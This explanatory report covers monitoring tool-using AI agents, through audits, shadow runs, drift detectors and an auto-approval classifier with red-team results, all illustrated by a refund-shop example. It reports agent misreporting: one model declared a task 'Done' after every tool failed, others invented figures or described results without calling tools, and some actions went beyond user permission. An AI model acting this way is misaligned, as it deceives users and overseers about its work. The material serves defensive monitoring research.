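Agents handled the silent failures badly. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another search term in 11 and never found the right one. In 41% of the 94 runs it told the user that no matches existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. The refund agent could pay the same refund twice this way. If it searches for earlier refunds under the status "refunded" but the payment company's term is "reversed", it will find none.

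Listing the permitted values in the tool definition nearly eliminated the problem. When the description of one field gave a single example, 12 models used an invalid value in all 88 attempts. After the definition listed every accepted value, they made no errors of this kind in 89 attempts. The shop can write this list itself and reject any request that uses an unlisted value, but someone then has to keep the list current.

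Li and colleagues studied services at one point in time, whereas El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, followed agents through a real upgrade. They used 180 tasks on GitLab, a web application for managing software projects, and let three memory systems learn on version 15. They then froze what each system had stored and ran the tasks on version 18, which has different page layouts. For comparison, they also ran each system on version 18 starting with an empty memory.

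| Memory system | Tasks completed from an empty memory | Tasks completed with the memory from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |

Old memories lowered the first two systems' performance by 14 and 11 percentage points. All three systems did better on the new version than on version 15 when they started afresh, so the new version was not harder. The losses were much smaller than in the calendar experiments, perhaps because an agent usually notices when a button it tries to click no longer exists.

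SKILL.nb, the authors' own system, lost almost nothing. It can store each step in three forms: code, a written procedure, and a short statement of the step's purpose. Checks run before and after each step. If the code fails its check, the agent tries the written procedure, and if that fails too, it works from the purpose alone. The fallback applies only to the step that failed, and the rest of the routine continues.

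On a harder set of 258 tasks from several websites, this mixture completed 38.4%, compared with 31.0% for a version that used only code and 33.3% for one that used only written procedures. Without the checks, success fell to 32.6%, and the rate at which updates broke something that had worked rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. El Hattami and colleagues acknowledge that the design depends on good checks. A check that tests only whether the payment system accepted the refund would let the 30-cent refunds through.

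### When the tool does report a failure

An error message should make it easier for an agent to adapt, because the agent then knows that something is wrong. Ye examined this with a set-shifting test, based on a psychological task where people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

The agent schedules meetings and has 15 tools for looking up free times, in three groups of five. All 15 do the same job, but only one group works at any time, and the others return a failure with no explanation. The agent is never told when the working group changes. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, A works again in some runs, B keeps working in others as a control, and C works for the first time in the rest. Each run branches once more after turn 65 and ends at turn 90.

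Ye measures how far the agent's calls follow the working group. After each scheduled change point, the share *s* is the fraction of its look-up calls that go to that group, and the accuracy Φ is the product of these shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sends 80% of its calls to the working group after one change and 50% after the next has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The product falls quickly as changes accumulate, so the measure is useful only for comparing agents after the same number of changes.

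An agent can also score low while doing good work. If it calls one working tool and one broken tool on every turn, its share is 0.5 and its score after two change points is 0.25, yet it can complete every task. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. When the working group changed from B to C, it called several groups at once and completed 87% of its tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more often stayed with groups that had stopped working, and completed 39%.

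DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to pick one group early and keep it. In one run it was still using group A at turn 41, though A had stopped working 25 turns earlier. It wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then took some meeting times from a time-zone tool, drafted the email and finished with "Done". Despite an error message, it did not try another group or tell the user about the problem.

Ye then added an instruction to keep using whichever tool had last succeeded, to switch groups as soon as it failed, and not to mix groups.

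| Model | Tasks completed when C first became the working group, without the instruction | Average accuracy without the instruction | Average accuracy with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Ye links the difference to general capability because the two models that responded also score higher on a broad index of benchmark results. Four models are too few to establish this, and the detailed runs suggest more specific reasons. GPT-5.5 was already finding the working group, so the ban on mixing groups would raise its score even if it completed few extra tasks. DeepSeek's main fault was staying with its early choice, which the instruction addresses directly.

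MiMo had a different problem. It had seldom settled on a single group in the first place. In one run without the instruction, it named the tools that had failed, then cycled through the same two groups again without trying the third. A rule about when to switch is little use to an agent that does not track which tools belong together. This does not explain Gemini's behavior, since Gemini usually settled on B and kept returning to it after it failed.

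A clearer error message did not solve the problem either. When failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, average accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though only four or five runs of each model received these messages. The shop may do better to have the surrounding program enforce the switch, for example by removing a courier's tracking tool from the agent's list after repeated failures. Ye mentions external control as a possibility but did not test it.

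### When the shop adds another routine

Adding a routine can also change conditions if the shop's guard is a language model that chooses among all the routines. The table breaks down the false admissions that Weber and Taneja found as their catalogue grew. Neither a large catalogue nor a similar procedure was enough alone to cause them.

| Procedures in the catalogue | One of them resembles the question | Unanswerable questions wrongly accepted |
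|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Yes | None in 66 attempts |
| 20 or more | No | None in 154 attempts |
| 20 or more | Yes | 18.8% |

Suppose the refund routine shares a catalogue with ten others, and the guard correctly declines to send it a customer's request for a partial refund over a missing kettle lid. The shop then adds ten routines for address changes, invoices and loyalty points. Although none of these involves refunds, the guard may start sending the kettle-lid requests to the refund routine. The same error can occur when the catalogue is already large and the shop adds the one routine that resembles those requests.

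Testing the routine on its usual requests would not reveal the problem, because the guard made no errors in 1,870 attempts at questions the procedures could answer.

The threshold of 20 comes from one model and one set of database questions. The safe results are uncertain, because the true error rate could still be about 4% even with no errors in 66 attempts. The 18.8% also has a wide interval, from 13.4% to 25.7%.

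Even so, if 30 of the shop's 200 unusual requests each day closely resemble a standard refund, a rate of 18.8% would send between five and six of them to the wrong routine, well above the routine's break-even point of two additional errors a day. The shop's original guard avoids this risk because its three coded tests return the same result however many other routines exist.

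## Monitoring a routine in use

An error log lists calls that failed, so it would reveal none of these problems. The 30-cent refunds, the duplicate payments and the kettle-lid requests that reach the wrong routine all end with the payment system confirming a payment. A faulty routine usually makes calls that succeed and returns plausible answers.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested how much harm a single wrong tool call can do when the tool accepts it. Seven models did the same tasks twice with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. In one run, a program changed one value in the agent's first tool call to a wrong value that the tool would still accept, such as Manchester instead of London. In the 376 pairs where the tools accepted every call of the altered run, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% in the unaltered runs to 71.0% in the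 altered ones. The agents received a result for the wrong city or patient and seldom requested the right one.

Gurram also tested a simple monitor that withheld an answer after the second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 of 475 answers. Without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, fewer than the roughly 130 wrong answers that withholding the same number at random would have caught. These are older models in a set-up that gave them little information about the tools, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

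Checking the format of each call works no better with newer agents. *Proxy Confidence* (2026), which uses open models to audit the calls of closed ones, scores each warning sign on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the sign perfectly separates right calls from wrong ones. A format check scored 0.50 to 0.51, because nearly all the calls had a valid format. A useful monitor has to compare the routine's decisions with something outside the routine.

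### Random audits

In a random audit, a person picks refunds at random from those the routine has already decided and works out what each decision should have been. If the routine gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance that n audits find only correct decisions is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 2.6% false-admission rate from Weber and Taneja's reworded questions, 114 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one error (1 − 0.974^114 ≈ 0.95). Process Excellence Network, a trade publication, estimates the number of audits needed for a 95% chance by dividing 3 by the error rate, which gives about 115 here. Both calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error, but tired reviewers miss some.

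An employee who audits 20 refunds a day needs about six days to audit 114. In that time the routine makes roughly 120 wrong decisions, about 21 a day. At 40 dollars each, those errors cost about 4,800 dollars, while the audits cost 57 dollars in wages. This is close to the worst case. On average, the employee finds the first error at about the 38th audit, after two days and 40 wrong refunds.

| Error rate | Audits for a 95% chance of finding an error | Days, at 20 audits a day | Wrong refunds by then |
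|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1,197 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 30 | 120 |
| 2.6% | 114 | 6 | 119 |
| 13.2% | 22 | 1 | 116 |

The last column hardly changes, because the employee audits one refund in 40 whatever the error rate. Each wrong refund therefore has a one-in-40 chance of being audited, and it takes about 120 wrong refunds to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A lower error rate only spreads those 120 over more days. To catch one sooner, the shop has to audit a larger share of refunds. With 80 audits a day, which cost 40 dollars, the number of wrong refunds needed falls to about 30.

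If 114 audits turn up one error, the true error rate could still be anything from almost zero to nearly 5%. But a script repeats its mistakes, so once staff find one, they can search the log for every other refund that met the same condition.

The shop can find errors faster if it can guess where they are and audit there. Weber and Taneja suggest sampling more heavily near the guard's boundary, though they propose this for shadow runs and have not tested it. Suppose all 21 of the day's errors fall among 80 refunds that only just qualify, such as those for goods worth 45 to 50 dollars. Auditing ten refunds from that group would give the shop a 95% chance of finding an error on the first day (1 − 0.74^10). Those ten audits would miss any errors elsewhere, so the shop should also keep auditing a random sample.

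Rare dangers require a different method from auditing a sample. If one request in 10,000 mentions an injury, an employee who audits 20 requests a day will see one about every 500 days. A program that searches every message for words such as "burned" or "hospital" is cheap to run and doesn't depend on which messages the employee happens to audit.

The shop should also show the auditor the order and payment records, on the same screen as the customer's message and the agent's summary. In Gurram's study, three people judged 100 agent runs by comparing each answer with a short description of the task. All three agreed on 91. For 85 of the runs, a program could check the agent's work against the tools' own data, and its verdict differed from the majority's on 18. A closer look at the data supported the program in 16 of these cases and was ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent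 had called no tool and had simply described a plausible result. An auditor who reads only the customer's message and the agent's summary has no better evidence than those three people had.

Using a language model instead of an employee makes audits cheaper, but the model needs the same records. Across all 1,085 pairs of runs in Gurram's main experiment, the program measured a rise of 22.0 percentage points in the error rate due to the altered call. A panel of three language models, given only the task descriptions, estimated the rise at 2.5 points.

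### Shadow runs

After launch, the routine and the reasoning agent swap their shadow-run roles. The routine decides refunds, and the reasoning agent works through a sample of the same requests without issuing any refunds. Weber and Taneja favour this method for live monitoring because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

The difficulty is that the fallback path disagrees with itself. Suppose the shop runs the reasoning agent twice on a batch of old refunds and gets different decisions on 5% of them. Even a perfect routine will then disagree with the agent about 5% of the time. If the routine also errs on 2.6% of requests, the two agree only when the agent gives its usual answer and the routine is right. The expected disagreement rate is

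1 − 0.95 × 0.974 = 0.0747

The shop has to distinguish 7.47% from 5%, a difference of 2.47 percentage points. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of comparisons:

N ≥ ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the normal disagreement rate and p₁ is the rate with the defect. The factor 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the defect. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.0747,

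N ≥ ((0.3585 + 0.2214) ÷ 0.0247)² ≈ 551

The NIST page also gives a continuity correction, recommended by the statisticians Fleiss, Levin and Paik, which raises this to about 592. The formula is an approximation, and one NIST criterion is that N × p₀, which is about 28 here, should be at least 5.

A less consistent agent makes the same defect much harder to see.

| How often the fallback path disagrees with itself | Comparisons needed to detect a 2.6% defect |
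|---|---|
| 5% | 551 |
| 10% | 1,084 |
| 20% | 2,345 |

Comparing only the amount and the recipient lowers this rate because differences in wording no longer count. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, does not remove all the variation. Weber and Taneja cite work that traces what remains to how a provider's computers group requests for processing. In their document-lookup experiment, accuracy differed by up to 11.8 percentage points between repeated runs of the same set-up, partly because each small difference affected what the guard learned next.

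Weber and Taneja propose paying for shadow runs with a share of the routine's savings. If the shop sets aside a tenth of the 72 dollars it saves each day, it can afford 72 comparisons a day at 10 cents each. Reaching 551 comparisons takes nearly eight days, during which the routine makes about 160 wrong decisions. Weber and Taneja point out that nobody has measured the detection rate for a 2.6% defect on such a budget, and the figures here are only calculated from assumed rates.

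Staff can find the defect sooner by reading the disagreements instead of counting them. In 114 comparisons, the shop should expect eight or nine disagreements, about three of them caused by the routine's errors. The comparisons cost 11.40 dollars, and reading all the disagreements, at a minute each, adds about 4.25 dollars. Auditing all 114 refunds by hand would cost 57 dollars. Counting is still useful where a person can't easily tell which decision was right.

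A shadow run misses any error that the routine and the shadow agent both make. If the returns policy in the shop's files is out of date, both will reach the same wrong answer. It also misses faults that arise only when the payment is made. Suppose the agent proposes a 30-dollar refund and the routine sends the number 30 to a payment system that counts in cents. The comparison will show a match, but the customer will receive 30 cents. A read-back catches that fault if the payment record shows the currency unit. Timing can also create a false disagreement, because a shadow agent that looks up the order after the routine has paid will find an existing refund and refuse a second one. To prevent this, the shop should save the order's details at the moment of decision and give the agent that copy.

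Using a different model for the shadow run may reduce shared errors. In *Proxy Confidence*, the gap between two unrelated models' scores for the same call was a fairly good warning sign, at 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.68 to 0.71 for variation among repeated answers. This is only indirect support, because those models scored calls rather than deciding cases afresh.

### Checks on the routine's assumptions

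Audits and shadow runs detect a fault after the routine has made wrong decisions. Checking the routine's assumptions can sometimes find the fault earlier. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats an outdated skill as a broken contract with its environment. The contract is the set of outside conditions the skill relies on, such as a web address, a software version or the name of a field.

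Their program, SkillGuard, builds this contract from the skill's text. It first uses fixed patterns to find explicit mentions of things like addresses and version numbers. A language model then adds assumptions that the text only implies, such as the format of a reply, and labels each item as operational or incidental. In a refund skill, the address the agent sends payments to is operational, while a link to the payment company's blog is incidental. SkillGuard ignores the incidental items and checks the others against a list of known changes or against live sources such as software registries. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 items.

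The labels prevent many false alarms. Checking addresses and versions without the labels raised an alarm in 40% of cases with no relevant change and detected only 30% of real changes. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases with no relevant change, 250 of which included a changed value that didn't affect the skill.

SkillGuard is much better at avoiding false alarms than at finding every fault. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 100% with all five language models tested. Its recall, the share of real changes that raised an alarm, ranged from 24% to 76% depending on the model. Those tests supplied the list of changes. In a harder test without one, the researchers determined which of 49 real skills were outdated, then ran SkillGuard against live sources. It flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22 outdated ones (86% precision and 55% recall). A later review found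 that the other two flagged skills were also outdated, but the researchers kept the original count. An alarm is therefore a good reason to look at a skill, but SkillGuard missed ten outdated skills in this test.

Recall also depends on the kind of change. With the best model, SkillGuard found every moved address and changed version number, but only 60% to 67% of changes to settings, data formats and functions that a supplier was retiring. If a payment company starts reading amounts in cents without moving an address or renaming a field, SkillGuard would probably miss the change unless a source it checks records it.

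Running the skill itself is more reliable. In a simulation by Fan and colleagues, trial runs found every change without a false alarm, though they treat this as an upper bound because it assumes a fully working environment. On a smaller scale, an employee or a program at the shop can refund a 30-dollar test order to the shop's own account each morning before the routine starts and check how much arrives.

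Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, describe a lighter check that runs every six hours. Tham works for the company behind the system, Unbrowse, which stores routes that agents can use to call websites directly. A background program makes safe, read-only calls to the stored addresses and compares the structure of each reply with the stored description. It flags an address if a field has disappeared or changed type. Automatic withdrawal after repeated failures was still unfinished. If the shop's 800 routine refunds arrive evenly over 24 hours, up to 200 could go through before a six-hourly check finds a change. The check would miss the switch to cents, because the amount would still be a number in the same field.

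A software release is a natural time to check, since the supplier usually publishes what changed, but an agent can't reliably update the skill by itself. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied skills that describe how to use a software project. It covered 105 releases from 57 projects and favoured releases likely to affect such skills, so its results do not show how often releases make skills outdated. In the median case, 92 lines of the old skills were wrong after the release. Nothing marked those lines as wrong, and an agent could still load and follow them.

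Six agents received the old skills and the full list of code changes, and had to correct the outdated lines without altering the others. Their F1 score combines the share of outdated lines that the agent changed with the share of its changes that were to outdated lines. The agents' average scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but only 55.7% of the old lines it changed were outdated. For MiniMax-M2.5, 74.9% of the old lines it changed were outdated, but it changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files were affected raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%. Newer models may do better, but the shop should still treat a skill that an agent has updated as a new routine and test it again.

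Notes and saved examples need the same attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, warns that an old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired. The survey found more work on storing and retrieving such information than on correcting or removing it. The shop can give each routine and note an expiry date, after which the agent may not use it until someone confirms it.

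### Drift detectors on the guard

The share of requests that the guard declines and sends to the fallback path is a useful signal that takes almost no extra work to collect. In the refund shop, this share is normally 20%. Weber and Taneja propose monitoring it with a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when a stream of data changes.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a widely used change detector. It keeps a window of recent observations, here a 1 for each declined request and a 0 for each admitted one. After each new request, it tests whether any split of the window into an older and a newer part gives two averages that differ by more than a threshold (*ADWIN*, software documentation on docs.rs). If one does, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window grows while the rate of declined requests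 is stable and shrinks after it changes, so the shop doesn't have to decide in advance whether to compare days or months.

In the basic version, the threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) ÷ 2m), where m = n₀n₁ ÷ (n₀ + n₁)

The window contains n requests, with n₀ in the older part and n₁ in the newer part. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms. Suppose a warehouse scanner stops recording goods as unopened, and the guard starts declining 35% of requests instead of 20%. With 1,000 earlier requests in the window and δ at 1%, ADWIN would raise an alarm after about 420 more requests, or less than half a day.

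That alarm warns of extra expense more than of wrong refunds, since the reasoning agent handles the declined requests. False admissions are much harder to detect this way, because a wrongly admitted request adds the same 0 to the window as a correct one. When the payment company switches to cents, the guard admits exactly the same requests as before and the decline rate doesn't move. When the larger catalogue sends five or six kettle-lid requests a day to the wrong routine, the rate slips from 20% to about 19.4%. ADWIN would need roughly 630,000 requests on each side of the change to notice, or more than a year and a half of each. (Versions with a tighter threshold need somewhat fewer.)

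A large increase in false admissions eventually shows up in the decline rate. If 50 customers a day learn to describe opened goods as unopened, the rate falls from 20% to 15%. With a week of earlier requests to compare, ADWIN would raise an alarm after five or six days and about 275 wrong refunds. But if a new product brings in 50 more unusual requests over the same period, the two changes cancel out and the average decline rate does not change.

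The shop can also run the detector on other figures, such as the shadow run's disagreement rate or the average refund paid. These are closer to what the shop wants to know, although data on the disagreement rate accumulates slowly, at 72 comparisons a day.

### Removing the routine's purpose

A routine could pass all these checks by doing what its designers intended, even if the shop no longer has a reason to do it. To address this problem, Weber and Taneja propose regularly running a simulated version of the outcome-devaluation test, which is used to detect habits in rats. They call a routine compulsive if it continues after its objective has lost its value. They report no results, so nobody yet knows how often the test would catch a bad routine or raise a false alarm.

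In the refund shop, staff could copy 50 past requests that the routine paid correctly and change one fact in each copy so that the refund no longer has a purpose. In some copies, the supplier has already sent a replacement, and in others, the customer's bank has already returned the money. Staff would run the routine on the originals and the copies in a test version of the payment system. A working routine pays the originals and passes the altered copies to the fallback path. The originals serve as the control group because a broken routine might also leave the altered copies unpaid.

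The shop's three-condition script will pay the refund in all 50 altered copies. The test is still useful because it makes staff list the reasons a refund could become pointless and add the ones they can check to the guard. It can reveal more about a skill that a model interprets, because the model may or may not notice the replacement. For both scripts and skills, the test covers only the reasons someone thought to simulate.

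### A monitoring plan for the refund agent

The refund shop needs several monitoring methods because no single one detects both faulty payments and wrongly admitted requests. The costs below use the shop's made-up prices, with staff time at 50 cents a minute.

| Check | How often | Cost per day | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back of the amount, currency and order | Every refund | Almost nothing | Payments that differ from what the routine intended |
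| Test refund to the shop's own account | Every morning and after each payment-system release | Almost nothing | Silent changes in the payment system |
| Check of the routine's listed assumptions | Every six hours and after each release | Almost nothing | Moved addresses, renamed fields, new versions |
| Shadow run, with staff reading the disagreements | 72 refunds a day | About $10 | False admissions that the reasoning agent would have handled correctly |
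| Random audit | 20 refunds a day | $10 | Errors that the routine and the reasoning agent share |
| Audit of refunds that only just qualify | 10 refunds a day | $5 | Errors near the guard's limits |
| Drift detector on the decline rate | Continuously | Almost nothing | Large changes in the mix of requests |
| Devaluation test | Monthly, and when a supplier changes its terms | About $1 | Refunds that no longer serve a purpose |

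The total is about 26 dollars a day. That is more than a third of the 72 dollars that the agent's routine saves, but only about 5% of the combined saving once the shop also stops paying an employee to approve each refund. A shop that keeps the employee can drop most of the audits, as long as she examines the refunds rather than approving them automatically.

If the shadow run and the random audit use different refunds, together they check 92 a day. With the 2.6% defect, they have a 91% chance of finding an error on the first day, and the chance reaches 95% after about 26 wrong refunds instead of 120. These figures assume that the reasoning agent gets those requests right. If it makes the same mistake as the routine, the shadow run won't detect the error, and the random audit alone again needs about six days to reach 95%.

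## When human reviewers approve by habit

The monitoring plan works only if the people who check refunds notice the wrong ones. An employee who has approved 400 similar refunds since the morning may approve the next one without reading it. If that refund is wrong, it still goes out, even though the shop has paid for a human check and its log records one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for larger pieces of work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through individual prompts by reflex.

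Many users have also turned off permission prompts for some or all commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Among all active command-line users, 5% allow any command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

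However, the 97% approval rate doesn't measure attention. Anthropic's earlier study of how people use agents found that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, according to the newsletter Latent Space. A reviewer who read every prompt and refused only those calls would approve more than 99%. The 39% rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, lists "No, keep planning" as the option for declining a plan. That option lets the user request changes, so some rejections are ordinary edits to a reasonable draft.

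The earlier study also found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). This could reflect growing trust, but manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

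### A planted command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the program replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

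The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automated classifier, a second model that judges whether an action should go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

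The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so adding human approval would have made almost no difference in this study.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one planted command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to plant the command. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 before seeing it, part of the decline would come from differences between testers rather than from longer sessions.

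### How the classifier replaces prompts

In auto mode, a classifier decides on most of the actions that a user would otherwise approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project, where users can review and reverse the changes. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it evaluates the action again, this time with reasoning.

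The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls the agent wants to make. The program removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Without those results, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a specific job number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. A shop that used this design for refunds would need coded checks to confirm the order, because the order record is a tool result and the classifier wouldn't receive it.

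When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the user has to approve actions again.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
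| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate in the second row could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A refund classifier could make the same mistake with a manager's note to "sort this customer out".

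Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, it announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow. It mainly argues that the realistic alternative is a person who approves nearly everything or has turned the prompts off. Auto mode also does not apply the broadest standing permissions, so users who had allowed every Python program get a new check.

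Convenience was another reason, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for hours. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. That figure compares people who chose the mode with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that the mode caused the difference.

Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and accepts that it may be a step backwards for someone who examines every action.

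### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the tester study and published the result in an announcement of the new default. The company had an interest in finding that prompts work badly, though this doesn't make the counts wrong. It also builds the classifier, so the planted commands may resemble those it designed the classifier to block. A test with commands chosen by someone else would give a fairer comparison.

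The testers had less reason to be careful than users working on their own projects, where a bad command could destroy their work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Sampling error matters much less, since a 95% interval around the 13.6% runs only from 11.6% to 15.8%.

For a second comparison, Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged and whose users had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

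These users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the risks of their work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, perhaps because it also flagged blocked attempts, the rate of harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting harm in every session would show whether the mode itself affects the rate of harm.

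Outside companies also tested auto mode. Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models even without the classifier, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

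This evidence is good reason to doubt that a person who answers dozens of prompts is a dependable safeguard, but the shop's own employee might catch more or less than 13.6% of wrong refunds.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

Independent evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's earlier and later reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The data contained 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025.

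The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. In the later period, 52% of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last.

In the same projects, monthly approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. So reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient, and agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller either.

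Yu, Jia and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, chiefly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since it gives reviewers less to object to. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out that it improved. The approval rates they found are far below 97%, which suggests that reviewing a whole pull request differs from answering a permission prompt.

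### How inattention distorts the figures

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of errors she catches. If a routine gets a share p of refunds wrong and the reviewer's sensitivity is s, she corrects a share p × s of all refunds, assuming she never changes a correct one. If she catches one error in five, a 10% error rate looks like 2%. That is below the 4% limit in the promotion example, so the agent would look good enough to work without approval.

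A clean record also becomes weaker evidence. If the reviewer catches one error in five, the 299 clean cases that earlier supported a claim that the error rate is below 1% support only a claim that it is below 5%.

In an audit, the chance of finding at least one error in n refunds becomes 1 − (1 − ps)^n. The table applies this formula to the 2.6% error rate used earlier, with the employee auditing 20 refunds a day. The 13.6% from the tester study is only an illustration, because an auditor who checks 20 refunds against the order and payment records should do better than a tester clicking through prompts.

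| Share of errors caught | A 10% error rate looks like | Audits for a 95% chance of finding a 2.6% error rate | Wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 114 | 119 |
| 50% | 5% | 229 | 238 |
| 20% | 2% | 575 | 598 |
| 13.6% | 1.4% | 846 | 880 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2,303 | 2,395 |

At 13.6%, the 114 audits planned earlier would have only a 33% chance of finding an error. Completing 846 audits takes about six weeks. The 880 wrong refunds, at 40 dollars each, cost about 35,000 dollars.

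Sensitivity also determines whether individual approval is worth its cost. An error rate of 2.6% on 800 refunds costs the shop about 832 dollars a day, and an employee who spends a minute on each refund costs 400 dollars a day. She saves the shop money only if she catches more than about 48% of the errors. If she catches 13.6%, she prevents about 113 dollars of losses a day.

Missed errors can also make the agent worse. If the shop saves every approved refund as an example for the agent to copy, and the reviewer catches one error in five, the other four become examples with a human's approval.

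### Losing the ability to judge

A reviewer may recover her attention after a night's rest, but skill she no longer uses is harder to restore. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that as an automated system does more, its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and so is least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

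In the refund shop, an employee who decides every request learns which suppliers send faulty goods and what a dishonest claim looks like. After a year of approving the agent's proposals, she may no longer recognise an unusual pattern. If the shop also stops requiring her approval, she will see only the exceptions, with no ordinary refunds to compare them with.

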